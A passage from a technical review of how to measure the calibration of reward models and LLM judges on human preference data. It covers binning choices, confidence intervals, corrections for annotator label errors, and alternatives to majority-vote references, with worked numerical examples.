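These results probably make the sweep look somewhat better than it is. All the curves that Roelofs and colleagues fitted rise steadily, so the simulations never violate the sweep's main assumption. They justify that assumption by arguing that models trained to maximise the likelihood of the labels should have a rising curve if they have enough data. The argument extends fairly naturally to reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry formula, but it is weaker for an LLM judge that never trained on these preferences. If such a judge is most confident when one response is much longer, and people dislike very long responses, its true accuracy could fall at high confidence. The sweep would then stop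 early and might merge the bins that contain the error.

Kängsepp and colleagues choose the number of bins by cross-validation. They show that binned ECE is equivalent to fitting a simple model to the test data, one that assumes every prediction within a bin is wrong by the same amount. They can therefore fit the model with different numbers of bins on part of the test data and choose the number that best predicts the remaining labels. On one artificial dataset of 3,000 examples, this method selected 14 bins. If each preference pair is entered in both orders, both copies have to stay in the same part of the data, or the check will reuse labels from the fit.

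### How the best number of bins grows

If the true frequency changes smoothly with the predicted probability, the error from using B bins of equal width is at most a constant times 1/B. With n samples, the sampling error is about √(B/n). The sum of the two errors is smallest when they are similar in size, which happens when B is about n^(1/3). The total error then falls roughly in proportion to n^(−1/3).

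*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives this rate for both equal-width and equal-mass bins, and *PAC-Bayes Analysis for Recalibration in Classification* (2024) reaches the same rate in a related setting. Halving the error takes eight times as many pairs rather than four, because the number of bins must also grow. The first paper also shows that assuming a smoother curve doesn't improve the rate for binned estimates, although other kinds of estimate could in principle benefit.

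The cube root of the sample size is 10 for 1,000 pairs and about 22 for 10,000, but these aren't recommended bin counts, because the theory leaves out a constant that depends on the model and minimises an upper bound on the error, not the error itself. It mainly shows that the usual 15 bins can't be right for both 500 pairs and 50,000.

The best number of bins also depends on the purpose. If the aim is to detect whether a model is miscalibrated at all, *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) gives the ratio of signal to noise as approximately

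nε² / √(2N)

In the formula, n is the number of examples, N is the number of bins, and ε is the size of the binned miscalibration. The formula applies when the signal is weak. Once the bins are narrow enough to reveal the miscalibration, using four times as many bins halves the ratio, and doubling the number of examples restores it.

Small errors are hard to detect with any of these methods. In a separate simulation, Roelofs and colleagues needed more than 10,000 examples to detect a miscalibration of 2 percentage points. With fewer than 500, they could reliably detect only errors above 10 points. Many human-labelled test sets for LLM judges have about 500 examples or fewer.

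### Confidence intervals

Researchers often put error bars on calibration scores with the *bootstrap*. They create many new datasets by drawing examples from the original one with replacement, then measure how much the score varies across them. The method works badly for a nearly calibrated model, because it treats chance gaps in the original data as real and then adds more chance variation.

Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues tested this on simulated datasets of 100 examples. When the true error was small, the 90% bootstrap intervals contained it far less than 90% of the time. They developed an interval for the squared calibration error that performed much better. It starts from the estimate

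(1/n) Σ_b [1/(n_b − 1)] Σ_{i≠j} (Y_i − f_i)(Y_j − f_j)

where i and j are two different examples in bin b. A single example's error multiplied by itself is never negative, even for a perfect model, and this is where the upward bias comes from. In a calibrated model the errors of two different examples are equally likely to reinforce or offset each other on average, so their product averages zero.

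Constructing the interval is complicated because the uncertainty shrinks at a rate that depends on whether the model is calibrated. With n samples and B bins, it shrinks as 1/√n if the model is miscalibrated and faster, as √B/n, if the model is perfectly calibrated. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues calculate an interval for the miscalibrated case, keep it from going below zero, and add zero when the estimate is small enough to be due to chance. Taking square roots of the endpoints puts the interval back on the probability scale.

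The choice of interval method changed the conclusion for a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease. Its estimated calibration error was 4.5%. The bootstrap interval ran from 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests that the model is miscalibrated. The new interval ran from 0 to 8.3%, so perfect calibration remained possible.

The interval is only for squared ECE, and the paper leaves ordinary ECE to future work. Taking the square root of squared ECE doesn't generally give ordinary ECE. The three-bin reward model, for example, has an ECE of 0.086, but the square root of its average squared gap is 0.102, because squaring gives more weight to the large gap at high confidence.

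Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues suggest using a number of bins proportional to n^(2/5) when the true frequency changes smoothly with the prediction. That number grows faster than n^(1/3), mainly because their correction allows narrower bins. With a constant of proportionality of 1, it is about 16 bins for 1,000 pairs and 40 for 10,000.

### Smoothing instead of binning

Kernel methods avoid bins, so a small change in a prediction can't move it from one bin to another. To estimate how often the model is right at a confidence of 0.70, they average the outcomes of all pairs, giving the most weight to those with predictions closest to 0.70. The analyst still has to choose the *bandwidth*, which sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. A wide bandwidth hides errors, as wide bins do, and a narrow one makes the estimate noisy.

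The evidence that smoothing makes the estimate more accurate is mixed. *A Consistent and Differentiable Lp Canonical Calibration Error Estimator* (2022) compared a kernel estimate with a binned one on 120 image classifiers and found that the two had similar bias and improved similarly with more data. The comparison may slightly favour the kernel method, since the paper treated the kernel estimate from 3,000 examples as the true value.

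Roelofs and colleagues tested a different kernel method, which had the lowest bias of any estimator for perfectly calibrated models but by far the highest for models with realistic errors. They suspect that its bandwidth rule suited the artificial data its developers had tested it on but didn't carry over to more realistic confidences.

Fitting a curve is another option. Kängsepp and colleagues fitted several standard curves to test data, including the one used in Platt scaling, and measured each curve's average distance from the diagonal. The curves were typically closer to the true relation than the bins were. A curve with only one or two adjustable numbers is less sensitive to noise, but it can miss an error that doesn't fit its shape, such as overconfidence only in predictions around 0.8.

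### What makes two scores comparable

Readers can compare two ECEs only if each paper reports the number of pairs, the number of bins, whether the bins have equal widths or equal counts, and the range they cover. The range matters because 15 bins between 0.5 and 1 are about twice as fine as 15 between 0 and 1. Each paper also has to report whether the score averages absolute or squared gaps and whether it is corrected for sampling error. Without these details, readers can't rule out that a fall from 0.045 to 0.014 happened only because the second paper used 10,000 pairs instead of 1,000.

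Testing both models on the same pairs with the same bins removes most of these differences, but not all. Suppose annotators split 95–5 on half of 1,000 pairs and 55–45 on the other half. One model tells the two groups apart and gives its picks probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.55. Another makes the same picks but gives all of them about 0.75. Both are perfectly calibrated, but with 15 equal-mass bins, the first would get an ECE of about 0.035 by chance and the second about 0.042. A paper that compares models should therefore report each model's simulated chance level next to its score.

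## What do labelling mistakes do to the score, and can they be corrected?

Collecting more pairs reduces chance variation in a calibration score but doesn't correct wrong labels. If every pair has a latent correct label that annotators sometimes miss, their mistakes shift the observed frequency in every bin by an amount that depends on how often they err. Analysts can undo the shift if they know the error rates. They usually don't, and the methods for estimating those rates rest on assumptions that preference data probably violate.

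### How mistakes shift the observed frequency

Take all the pairs to which a model gives the same probability that response A is better, and let m be the share in which A really is better. When A is better, annotators pick it with probability b, the *true-positive rate*. When B is better, they pick A by mistake with probability a, the *false-positive rate*. (These aren't the a and b of Platt scaling.) The share of labels that favour A is therefore

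mb + (1 − m)a = a + (b − a)m

ECE compares the model's probability with this observed rate, although the analyst wants to compare it with m.

If annotators err on 20% of pairs, whichever response is better, then a is 0.2, b is 0.8, and the observed rate is 0.2 + 0.6m. When A is better in 95% of the pairs (m = 0.95), it receives only 77% of the labels. A model that correctly assigns A a probability of 0.95 on these pairs therefore looks 18 points overconfident, while one that assigns 0.77 looks perfectly calibrated even though it is 18 points underconfident about which response is better.

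The table shows the observed rate for other values.

| True rate | 10% of labels wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

With an error rate e, the shift is e × (2m − 1) towards 0.5. It is zero for evenly balanced pairs and largest for pairs where the model has good reason to be confident. Such mistakes make a well-calibrated model look overconfident.

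An error rate of 20% is plausible. Two annotators who each err independently on 20% of pairs would agree on 68% of them (0.8² + 0.2²). The often-quoted 73% agreement on responses to instructions would imply an error rate of about 16%, if all the disagreement came from independent mistakes.

With a million pairs, the observed rate in the example would still be 0.77, only measured more precisely. More annotators per pair don't necessarily help either. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) shows that when error rates are constant, any fixed rule for combining labels leads to another formula of the same form, whose result equals m at every value of m only if the combined label is never wrong. Averaging three annotators' labels in the example still gives 0.77, while a majority vote would be wrong on about 10% of pairs and give 0.86.

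The two kinds of error may not be equally common. Annotators who favour the response they see first might pick it 90% of the time when it is better and 30% of the time when it is worse. If the two responses are equally likely to be better, annotators would pick the first 60% of the time, and a model that gave it 0.50 would look underconfident. Entering each pair in both orders averages the two error rates to 20% in each direction. This removes the bias towards the first response, but the shift towards 0.5 remains.

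### Mistakes in the training labels

Mistakes in the training labels change the model's probabilities instead of the observed frequencies. A reward model that fits its training data well learns the rate at which annotators picked A, mistakes included. For pairs where A is better 95% of the time, and with 20% of labels wrong wherever there are mistakes, the possible combinations are:

| Training labels | Test labels | Model gives | Observed rate | The model looks |
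|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 0.95 | 0.95 | Calibrated |
| Correct | 20% wrong | 0.95 | 0.77 | Overconfident |
| 20% wrong | Correct | 0.77 | 0.95 | Underconfident |
| 20% wrong | 20% wrong | 0.77 | 0.77 | Calibrated |

Developers often split one dataset into training and test sets, which is the case in the last row. A low ECE then shows that the model has learned how these annotators label, but gives little information about which response is better.

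Shen and colleagues tested how wrong training labels affect reward models. They used four public preference datasets: HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness), UltraFeedback (machine-generated preferences), LMSYS (votes on chatbot answers) and SafeRLHF (safety). They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the training pairs, and trained reward models from four base models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The table gives the accuracy on held-out pairs after they swapped 30% of the training pairs, as a percentage of the model's peak accuracy.

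| Training data | Opt-350m | TinyLlama-1B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that performance is unaffected until 30–40% of the labels are wrong. That is a little generous, because even a model reduced to guessing would keep a large share of its peak accuracy. If Llama2-7B had peaked at 70% on HH-RLHF, keeping 78.9% of that would leave it at 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Most of the other figures do show a small loss. On RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, accuracy on ordinary chat and safety questions also held up until about 40% of the labels were wrong. On the harder chat questions and the reasoning questions, most of the models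 were too weak to reveal an effect.

The formula explains why swapping labels does little harm to accuracy. With 30% of labels swapped, the model learns to give 0.3 + 0.4m, which is above 0.5 exactly when m is. When m is 0.95, the model gives 0.68, so it is less sure but still picks the same response. As Shen and colleagues swapped more labels, the models' probabilities moved closer to 0.5.

The probabilities of models trained on HH-RLHF and LMSYS collapsed towards 0.5 soonest. Shen and colleagues suggest that HH-RLHF may have contained more mistakes to begin with. Existing mistakes would add to those introduced by swapping labels. If 16% of the original labels were wrong, swapping 30% of all labels at random would leave about 36% wrong.

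A Llama2-7B-chat reward model trained on UltraFeedback had a lower calibration error when 30% of its training labels were swapped. Its ECE on RewardBench fell from 0.183 to 0.086, measured against the same test labels.

Pulling probabilities towards 0.5 can reduce the error only if they were too extreme. Suppose a model gives 0.95 on pairs where it is right 75% of the time, a gap of 0.20. After training on 30% swapped labels, it gives about 0.68. If it is still right 75% of the time, the gap shrinks to 0.07. But if the original model had been right 95% of the time, the same training would have created a gap of 0.27. The fall in ECE is therefore evidence that the original model was overconfident on this benchmark. It is not a reason to prefer noisier training data, since temperature scaling can make probabilities less extreme without damaging anything.

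When half the labels are swapped, they carry no information, and the model predicts about 0.5 for every pair. Shen and colleagues point out that a trivial predictor that always gives the average label has an ECE of zero. They report ECE values for only one dataset and one model, without error bars, so the size of the drop may not carry over to other datasets or models.

### Removing the mistakes from the score

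Solving the formula for m gives a way to correct noisy test labels:

m = (observed rate − a) / (b − a)

In *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, Penso (2025) builds this correction into ECE with equal-mass bins, which he calls *adaptive ECE*. A model's confidence doesn't depend on the labels, so only the accuracy in each bin needs correcting. With two possible labels and a label error rate e, the corrected accuracy is (observed accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e). The analyst needs to know e, but not which labels are wrong.

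Applied to the three-bin reward model, the correction changes the verdict:

| Average confidence | Agreement observed | Corrected for 10% wrong | Corrected for 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 52% | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| 0.75 | 66% | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| 0.95 | 78% | 85.0% | 96.7% |
| **ECE** | 0.086 | 0.053 | 0.017 |

If annotators err on 20% of pairs, the model that looked badly overconfident is nearly calibrated, and slightly underconfident in the upper two bins. An error rate of 30% would put the corrected accuracy in the top bin at 120%, which is impossible. Ignoring chance variation, the 78% agreement in that bin means the error rate can't exceed 22%.

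Penso also gives a version for any number of labels, which could handle ties. It needs a matrix P of the probabilities of each recorded label given each correct label. For each bin, the analyst tabulates the model's verdicts against the recorded labels and multiplies the table by the inverse of P. The result estimates the same table with correct labels, and the sum of its diagonal is the corrected accuracy.

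He tested the correction on medical images, using it to choose the temperature in temperature scaling. One dataset was *ChestX-ray14*, a set of chest X-rays labelled with the patient's disease. With 20% of the labels corrupted, ordinary temperature scaling gave one network an adaptive ECE of 11.9%, compared with 1.9% without scaling. The corrected version gave 1.5%, the same as temperature scaling with clean labels. Two other networks gave similar results.

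The networks classified 66% of images correctly but matched only about 53% of the corrupted labels, so ordinary temperature scaling lowered their confidence about 13 points too far. This error is close to what the formula predicts.

Hanada and Futami's *Noise Corrected ECE* extends the idea to several annotators with different error rates. It corrects each label before averaging. Write L = 1 if an annotator picked response A and L = 0 if she picked B. Her corrected label is

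(L − a) / (b − a)

If 20% of votes are wrong, the correction replaces a vote for A with 1.33 and a vote for B with −0.33. Neither number is a valid probability, but on average they equal the true label. When A is better, 80% of votes are for A, and the average is 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1. When B is better, it is 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0. The ECE formula then uses the corrected labels.

If an item has several labels, the method takes a weighted average of the corrected labels. Random variation is lowest when the weights are inversely proportional to each annotator's variance after correction. If one annotator errs on 10% of pairs and another on 30%, the first would get about 90% of the weight.

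### What the correction costs

Hanada and Futami bound the error of their score by the sum of three terms. Two are the binning and sampling errors that also affect ordinary ECE. The third comes from errors in the estimates of a and b.

The correction increases chance variation because it divides by b − a. For a perfectly calibrated model with 1,000 pairs, 15 equally full bins and a true rate of 0.7, the expected ECE from chance alone is 0.045 with clean labels. The corrected score would average about 0.079 with 20% of labels wrong and 0.12 with 30% wrong. Bringing it back to 0.045 with 20% of labels wrong would take roughly three times as many pairs.

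Dividing by b − a also magnifies errors in the estimated rates. Suppose careful reviewers recheck 200 pairs and find that annotators erred on 20%, with a standard error of about 3 points. If the observed rate in a bin is 0.77, an error rate of 17% implies a true rate of 0.91, and 23% implies 1.00. A developer could report the corrected ECE for several plausible error rates to show how much it depends on the estimate. Hanada and Futami's bound can't serve as a confidence interval, because its third term contains the true error rates.

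If the estimates of a and b improve fast enough, the corrected score approaches the true ECE at the usual n^(−1/3) rate, though with larger constants. Noisy labels therefore don't prevent an accurate estimate in principle.

### Estimating error rates without the right answers

Labels from a single annotator aren't enough to determine her error rate. Hanada and Futami construct a case in which the same predictions and labels are consistent with either a 20% error rate and a true ECE of 0.125 or a 10% error rate and a true ECE of 0.156. No amount of further data from that annotator would show which is correct.

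Two annotators' labels alone are not enough to determine their error rates either. Annotators with error rates of 20% and 30% agree on 62% of pairs, but so do annotators with error rates of 10% and 35%.

The model's scores can supply the missing information. We can split the pairs into two groups, one where the model gives a low probability that A is better and one where it gives a high probability. In each group, we record how often the first annotator picks A, how often the second does, and how often both do. That gives six numbers for six unknowns: a and b for each annotator, and the share of pairs in each group where A is better.

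Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Low group | High group |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 picks A | 32% | 68% |
| Annotator 2 picks A | 38% | 62% |
| Both pick A | 16% | 46% |

Between the groups, the share of pairs where annotator 1 picks A rises by 36 points, and annotator 2's share rises by 24. Both saw the same pairs, so b − a for annotator 2 must be two thirds of its value for annotator 1. How often both pick A then determines the actual values. In the low group, if their choices were unrelated, both would pick A about 12% of the time (0.32 × 0.38). The observed rate is 4 points higher because both annotators are tracking the correct answer.

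Only one solution fits all six numbers. In it, annotator 1 errs on 20% of pairs and annotator 2 on 30%, and A is better in 20% of the low group and 80% of the high group.

The model doesn't have to be calibrated for this to work, but A must be better more often in one group than in the other. Each annotator must be more likely to pick A when it is better than when it is worse, and must have the same error rates in both groups. The annotators' errors must also be independent given the correct label.

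With three annotators, the labels alone are enough. The simplest case has equal errors in both directions and A better in half the pairs. If two annotators have error rates e₁ and e₂, then

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

Suppose annotators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (1 − 2e₁)² = 0.64, so annotator 1 errs on 10% of pairs. Annotator 2 errs on 20% and annotator 3 on 30%.

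The general version is Dawid and Skene's 1979 model. Hanada and Futami fit it with an algorithm that alternates between estimating the correct labels from the current error rates and estimating the error rates from those labels. The analyst has to assume that annotators are right more often than wrong, since the labels would look the same if every correct answer and every error rate were reversed.

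*MultiPref* and *HelpSteer3-Preference* both have enough labels per comparison for this. However, Hanada and Futami assume that the same annotators label every item. In crowdsourced data, different people usually label different items, so an analyst who treats the first and second labels as coming from the same two annotators throughout estimates averages over many people.

### How well Noise Corrected ECE works

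In simulations with three annotators and 8,000 examples, Hanada and Futami used all the examples both to estimate the error rates and to compute the score. For two miscalibrated models, with true ECEs of 0.090 and 0.083, the corrected score's average error was below 0.005. For a perfectly calibrated model it was 0.013, because chance variation keeps the score above zero even after correction. For one of the miscalibrated models, a plain majority vote did about as well.

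They also used corrected labels to recalibrate models, which means adjusting the probabilities that a trained model outputs. Their simplest method divides the predictions into bins and replaces each prediction with its bin's average label. On four tabular datasets with simulated annotators, the models started with an average ECE of 0.080, measured against the original labels. Recalibrating to the averaged noisy labels raised it to 0.101, while recalibrating to corrected labels lowered it to 0.014.

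Corrected temperature scaling was less reliable and gave slightly worse results on one dataset. The tests also favoured the method, because the simulated annotators had constant, independent error rates.

Human labels provide a harder test. *CIFAR-10N* contains 50,000 small photographs, each with an original benchmark label and three further labels from different people. Hanada and Futami reduced the task to deciding whether a photograph showed an animal or a vehicle. They took the probabilities from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and calculated their ECE in three ways. The table shows the results.

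| Model | Against original labels | Against average human votes | Noise Corrected ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not recalibrated | 0.021 | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| Recalibrated to average human votes | 0.044 | 0.005 | 0.047 |
| Recalibrated to corrected labels | 0.005 | 0.043 | 0.005 |

Recalibrating to the human votes greatly improved calibration as measured against those votes, while recalibrating to corrected labels made it worse. Both effects were reversed when calibration was measured against the original labels. Noise Corrected ECE used only the human votes, yet it came within 0.003 of the ECE based on the original labels in all three cases.

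This is encouraging because the human errors were not designed to fit the assumptions, and an earlier study of the dataset found that the errors depended on the image. But the result may not carry over to preference data, because whether a photograph shows an animal or a vehicle is hardly a matter of opinion. Preference data also rarely come with the reference answers needed to repeat the check.

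### Mistakes on close pairs

Both corrections assume that, among pairs with the same correct label, annotators' error rates don't vary with the model's prediction. Preference data probably violate this assumption. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators agreed less as the two responses became closer in quality. People who compared answers to their own ChatGPT queries also reversed their choice more often when they had called one response only slightly better. A good reward model gives such pairs probabilities near 0.5, so labelling mistakes are more likely at those predictions.

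Suppose half the pairs are close and half are clear. Annotators err on 35% of the close pairs and 5% of the clear ones, an average of 20%. The model assigns its favoured response a probability of 0.60 on close pairs and 0.95 on clear ones, and these probabilities are perfectly calibrated to the correct labels.

| | Model gives | Observed rate | Corrected with the 20% average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close pairs | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
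| Clear pairs | 0.95 | 0.905 | 1.175 |

Correction raises the ECE from 0.058 to 0.138, even though the average error rate is exactly right, because it does too little for the close pairs and far too much for the clear ones. Penso limits corrected accuracies to the range from 0 to 1, which would reduce the ECE to 0.050. Corrected values well above 1 are a warning that the error rate isn't constant.

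Varying difficulty also distorts the estimated error rates. In the example, two annotators would agree on 54.5% of the close pairs and 90.5% of the clear ones, or 72.5% overall. An analyst who assumed a constant error rate would infer that each annotator errs on 16% of pairs, when the true average is 20%. The estimate is too low because both annotators' mistakes fall mostly on the close pairs, so they are not independent.

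An analyst could estimate separate error rates for each range of the model's predictions. Hanada and Futami mention this option, but their guarantees don't automatically apply to it. The analyst also couldn't use the two-annotator method, which relies on the error rates being the same in both groups. Separate rates would solve only part of the problem, because pairs with the same prediction can still differ in difficulty.

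Shared biases are harder to detect. If three annotators all prefer the longer response on the same 20% of pairs and are wrong each time, they agree perfectly and the estimated error rate is zero. A reward model trained on similar labels may have the same bias. If it gives the longer response a 0.95 probability of being better, annotators pick that response 95% of the time, and it is better only 75% of the time, the model looks perfectly calibrated but is 20 points overconfident. Random mistakes would have made the model look more overconfident than it was.

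Some violations of the Dawid–Skene model's assumptions can be detected in the data. Three annotators produce seven independent frequencies, but the model has seven unknowns, so no frequencies are left to test it. Four annotators produce 15 frequencies for nine unknowns, so a poor fit would indicate that the assumptions are wrong, though a good fit wouldn't show that they are right.

### Pairs without a right answer

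Hanada and Futami state that their method assumes one meaningful outcome, so that disagreement reflects imperfect measurement rather than equally valid answers. This assumption is reasonable when one of the two responses contains an arithmetic error, but doubtful when one reply to a grieving user is religious and the other is secular.

An analyst can't tell from the labels alone whether annotators disagree because they make mistakes or because their tastes differ. Suppose people's tastes split 70–30 on every pair, nobody makes a mistake, and a model gives the more popular response a probability of 0.70. If three people label each pair and the responses appear in random order, the labels have the same distribution as they would if every pair had a right answer and annotators erred 30% of the time. Adding annotators or pairs wouldn't distinguish the two cases. An analyst who assumes every pair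 has a right answer would estimate an error rate of 30%, correct the observed rate from 0.70 to (0.70 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 1, and conclude that the model is 30 points underconfident, even though its prediction exactly matches how often people choose the more popular response.

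## What goes wrong when the majority vote is the reference?

If people disagree because their tastes differ, correcting for labelling mistakes makes a perfect forecast look underconfident. Scoring against the majority vote can have the same effect, even without that correction.

### A perfect forecast with a poor score

Baan and colleagues reasonably require a calibration measure to treat a model as perfectly calibrated if it predicts the annotator distribution exactly. They show that ECE fails this requirement when the majority label is the reference.

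Their argument uses an imaginary model that knows the vote shares for every item and gives them as its probabilities. Its most probable label is always the one most annotators chose, so its accuracy is 1 in every bin. Its confidence is the majority's share of the votes, which is below 1 whenever anyone dissented. The gap in each bin is therefore 1 minus the average majority share, and the weighted sum is

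ECE = 1 − average majority share

If annotators split 60–40 on half the pairs and 90–10 on the other half, the average majority share is 0.75, and a model that predicts these shares exactly has an ECE of 0.25 against the majority vote. Collecting more pairs doesn't change this. Changing the bins doesn't either, because the model's probability for the majority response is below 1 on every pair, so the gaps never cancel. The model could reach an ECE of zero only by giving every majority response a probability of 1, including those that won 60–40.

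The formula assumes that the majority label comes from the same votes the model predicts. Real models predict a population's preferences, and a small panel from that population sometimes votes against the population's majority. The false error therefore depends on the size of the panel. The table shows how many percentage points too low a forecast would look if it exactly matched the population's split.

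| Population split | 1 label | 3 labels | 5 labels | 9 labels | 101 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 38 |
| 70–30 | 0 | 8 | 14 | 20 | 30 |
| 90–10 | 0 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

Adding two more annotators makes the majority label a better guide to which response most people prefer, but a worse guide to how many people prefer it. The same model would get different calibration errors on two test sets that differed only in having three or nine labels per pair of responses.

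### The test on ChaosNLI

Baan and colleagues tested their argument on *ChaosNLI*, a dataset in which 100 annotators per item read a sentence and decide whether a second statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The items were chosen because at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed on them, so disagreement is much more common than in ordinary data. In one item, the sentence described an elderly woman crafting a design on a loom, and the statement was that she is sewing. 35 annotators called the statement correct, 34 incorrect and 31 neither.

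The researchers trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on ordinary data for this task and tested it on about 1,500 ChaosNLI items. Its ECE against the majority labels was 0.14, and temperature scaling lowered this to 0.03. The perfect model, which gave the exact vote shares, had an ECE of 0.25, which was worse than RoBERTa's both before and after scaling.

The 0.03 is a best case, because the researchers chose the temperature, 2.0, that gave the lowest ECE on the test items. They wanted to see the most that temperature scaling could achieve.

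### Measuring the match with the annotators

Baan and colleagues propose replacing ECE with three measures that compare the model's probabilities f with the observed vote shares π̄ on each item.

The *entropy calibration error* is H(f) − H(π̄), where H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the labels. A negative value means that the model is more certain than the annotators are as a group. The *ranking calibration score* is the share of items on which the model puts all the labels in the same order as the votes do. The *distribution calibration error* is the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities:

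½ Σ_c |f_c − π̄_c|

If a model assigns three labels probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the vote shares are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30, the absolute differences are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20, and the distance is 0.20.

All three measures become simpler for preference pairs without ties. The distribution error is |f − π̄|, and the ranking score is accuracy against the majority. The entropy error does not depend on which response the model favours. If a model gives A a probability of 0.70 and 70% of annotators chose B, the entropy error is zero but the distribution error is 0.40.

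On ChaosNLI, the results were as follows. The entropy error is the average absolute value.

| | RoBERTa | After temperature scaling | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Majority-label ECE | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Ranking score | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Entropy error | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Distribution error | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

Temperature scaling removed most of the ECE but brought the model's predictions only slightly closer to the annotators' judgments. It left fewer items with very large errors, but also fewer on which the model matched the annotators almost exactly. The average signed entropy error rose from −0.26 to 0.12, so the model went from too certain to too uncertain on average.

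To judge how good 0.22 is, Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item and used each label's share of those 20 to predict its share of all 100. These predictions were far closer to the annotators' votes than RoBERTa's were at either temperature. On an item that splits 75–20–5, for example, a sample of 20 votes would be off by about 0.09 on average.

ECE can be low even when the distribution error is not. Suppose annotators split 75–25 on each of 100 pairs. A perfect model gives the more popular response a probability of 0.75 every time. A second model also gives one response in each pair a probability of 0.75, but on 26 of the pairs that response is the less popular one.

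| | Perfect model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-label ECE | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Entropy error | 0 | 0 |
| Ranking score | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Distribution error | 0 | 0.13 |

The second model gets a good ECE because it picks the wrong response about as often as annotators dissent, even though the two rates are unrelated. RoBERTa after temperature scaling was similar, since it was right on 74% of items and the average majority share was 75%.

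### Is the distribution error a proper scoring rule?

The distribution error is not a *proper scoring rule* when it is computed on single annotators' labels, although Baan and colleagues say it is one and list that as an advantage. A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster states the true probabilities, which would make the distribution error safe to use for choosing between models. Single labels are the relevant case because the definition concerns a forecast and a single outcome, which here is one annotator's label.

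If an annotator chose label c, the vote share is 1 for c and 0 for everything else, and the total variation distance is 1 − f_c. The average over annotators is

Σ_c π_c (1 − f_c) = 1 − Σ_c π_c f_c

This is linear in the forecast, so moving probability from a less popular label to a more popular one always improves it. The best forecast therefore puts all the probability on the majority label. The table shows this for a pair that splits 70–30. It also includes the *Brier score*, a proper scoring rule that takes the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome.

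| Forecast for the popular response | Expected distribution error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

This objection does not undermine the ChaosNLI results, because the average of 100 votes is close to the true distribution, and the distance to a known distribution is smallest when the forecast equals it. But a developer with one label per pair who used distribution error to choose a reward model would favour the most extreme model, which is the same mistake as reporting mean absolute error as calibration. Collecting a few votes per item reduces the distortion but does not remove it. The squared gap that Halpern and colleagues use is safer, because random variation in the votes adds the same amount to every forecast's expected squared gap, so the best forecast is still the true share.

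### Keeping ECE and changing the label

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, accept the criticism of majority labels but keep ECE. They draw one label per item at random from the annotators' votes, compute ECE against the drawn labels, and average the results over 100 repetitions. They call the drawn label the "true label", but it is one annotator's vote rather than a latent correct label, so "random-annotator ECE" is a clearer name for the score. They defend the score as a practical measure of the overconfidence a user would experience if one person judged each prediction.

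With this change, the perfect model's calibration error is zero apart from chance variation, because when it gives a response a probability of 0.75, a random annotator agrees 75% of the time. The second model from the 75–25 example no longer looks well calibrated. Annotators agree with its favourite on 0.74 × 0.75 + 0.26 × 0.25 = 62% of draws, so it is 13 points overconfident.

In that example the random-annotator ECE equals the distribution error, but the ECE is usually lower because errors on different items in a bin can cancel. Tao and colleagues therefore also report the Brier score and the log loss (the −log P penalty used in training reward models), computing both against the vote shares.

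On ChaosNLI, Baan and colleagues found that temperature scaling left their model less certain than the annotators, while Tao and colleagues found that it left two other models overconfident. Both findings can be true of a single model. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability, regardless of which label gets the most. A model can spread its probability as evenly as the annotators spread their votes and still be overconfident, if it often gives the most probability to a label that few of them chose.

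### Why fitting to majority labels makes a model too confident

Tao and colleagues illustrate the problem with artificial data in three clusters. All annotators give one outer cluster label 0 and the other label 2. In the middle cluster, 70% of annotators choose label 1 and 30% choose label 2, so the majority label is always 1. The researchers trained a small neural network on the majority labels, then recalibrated it with three standard methods, again using majority labels. One of these methods, histogram binning, replaces each prediction with the observed frequency in its bin.

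| | Majority-label ECE | Random-annotator ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Not recalibrated | 3.25% | 6.26% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.11% | 9.64% |
| Platt scaling | 0.68% | 9.70% |
| Histogram binning | 1.32% | 9.65% |

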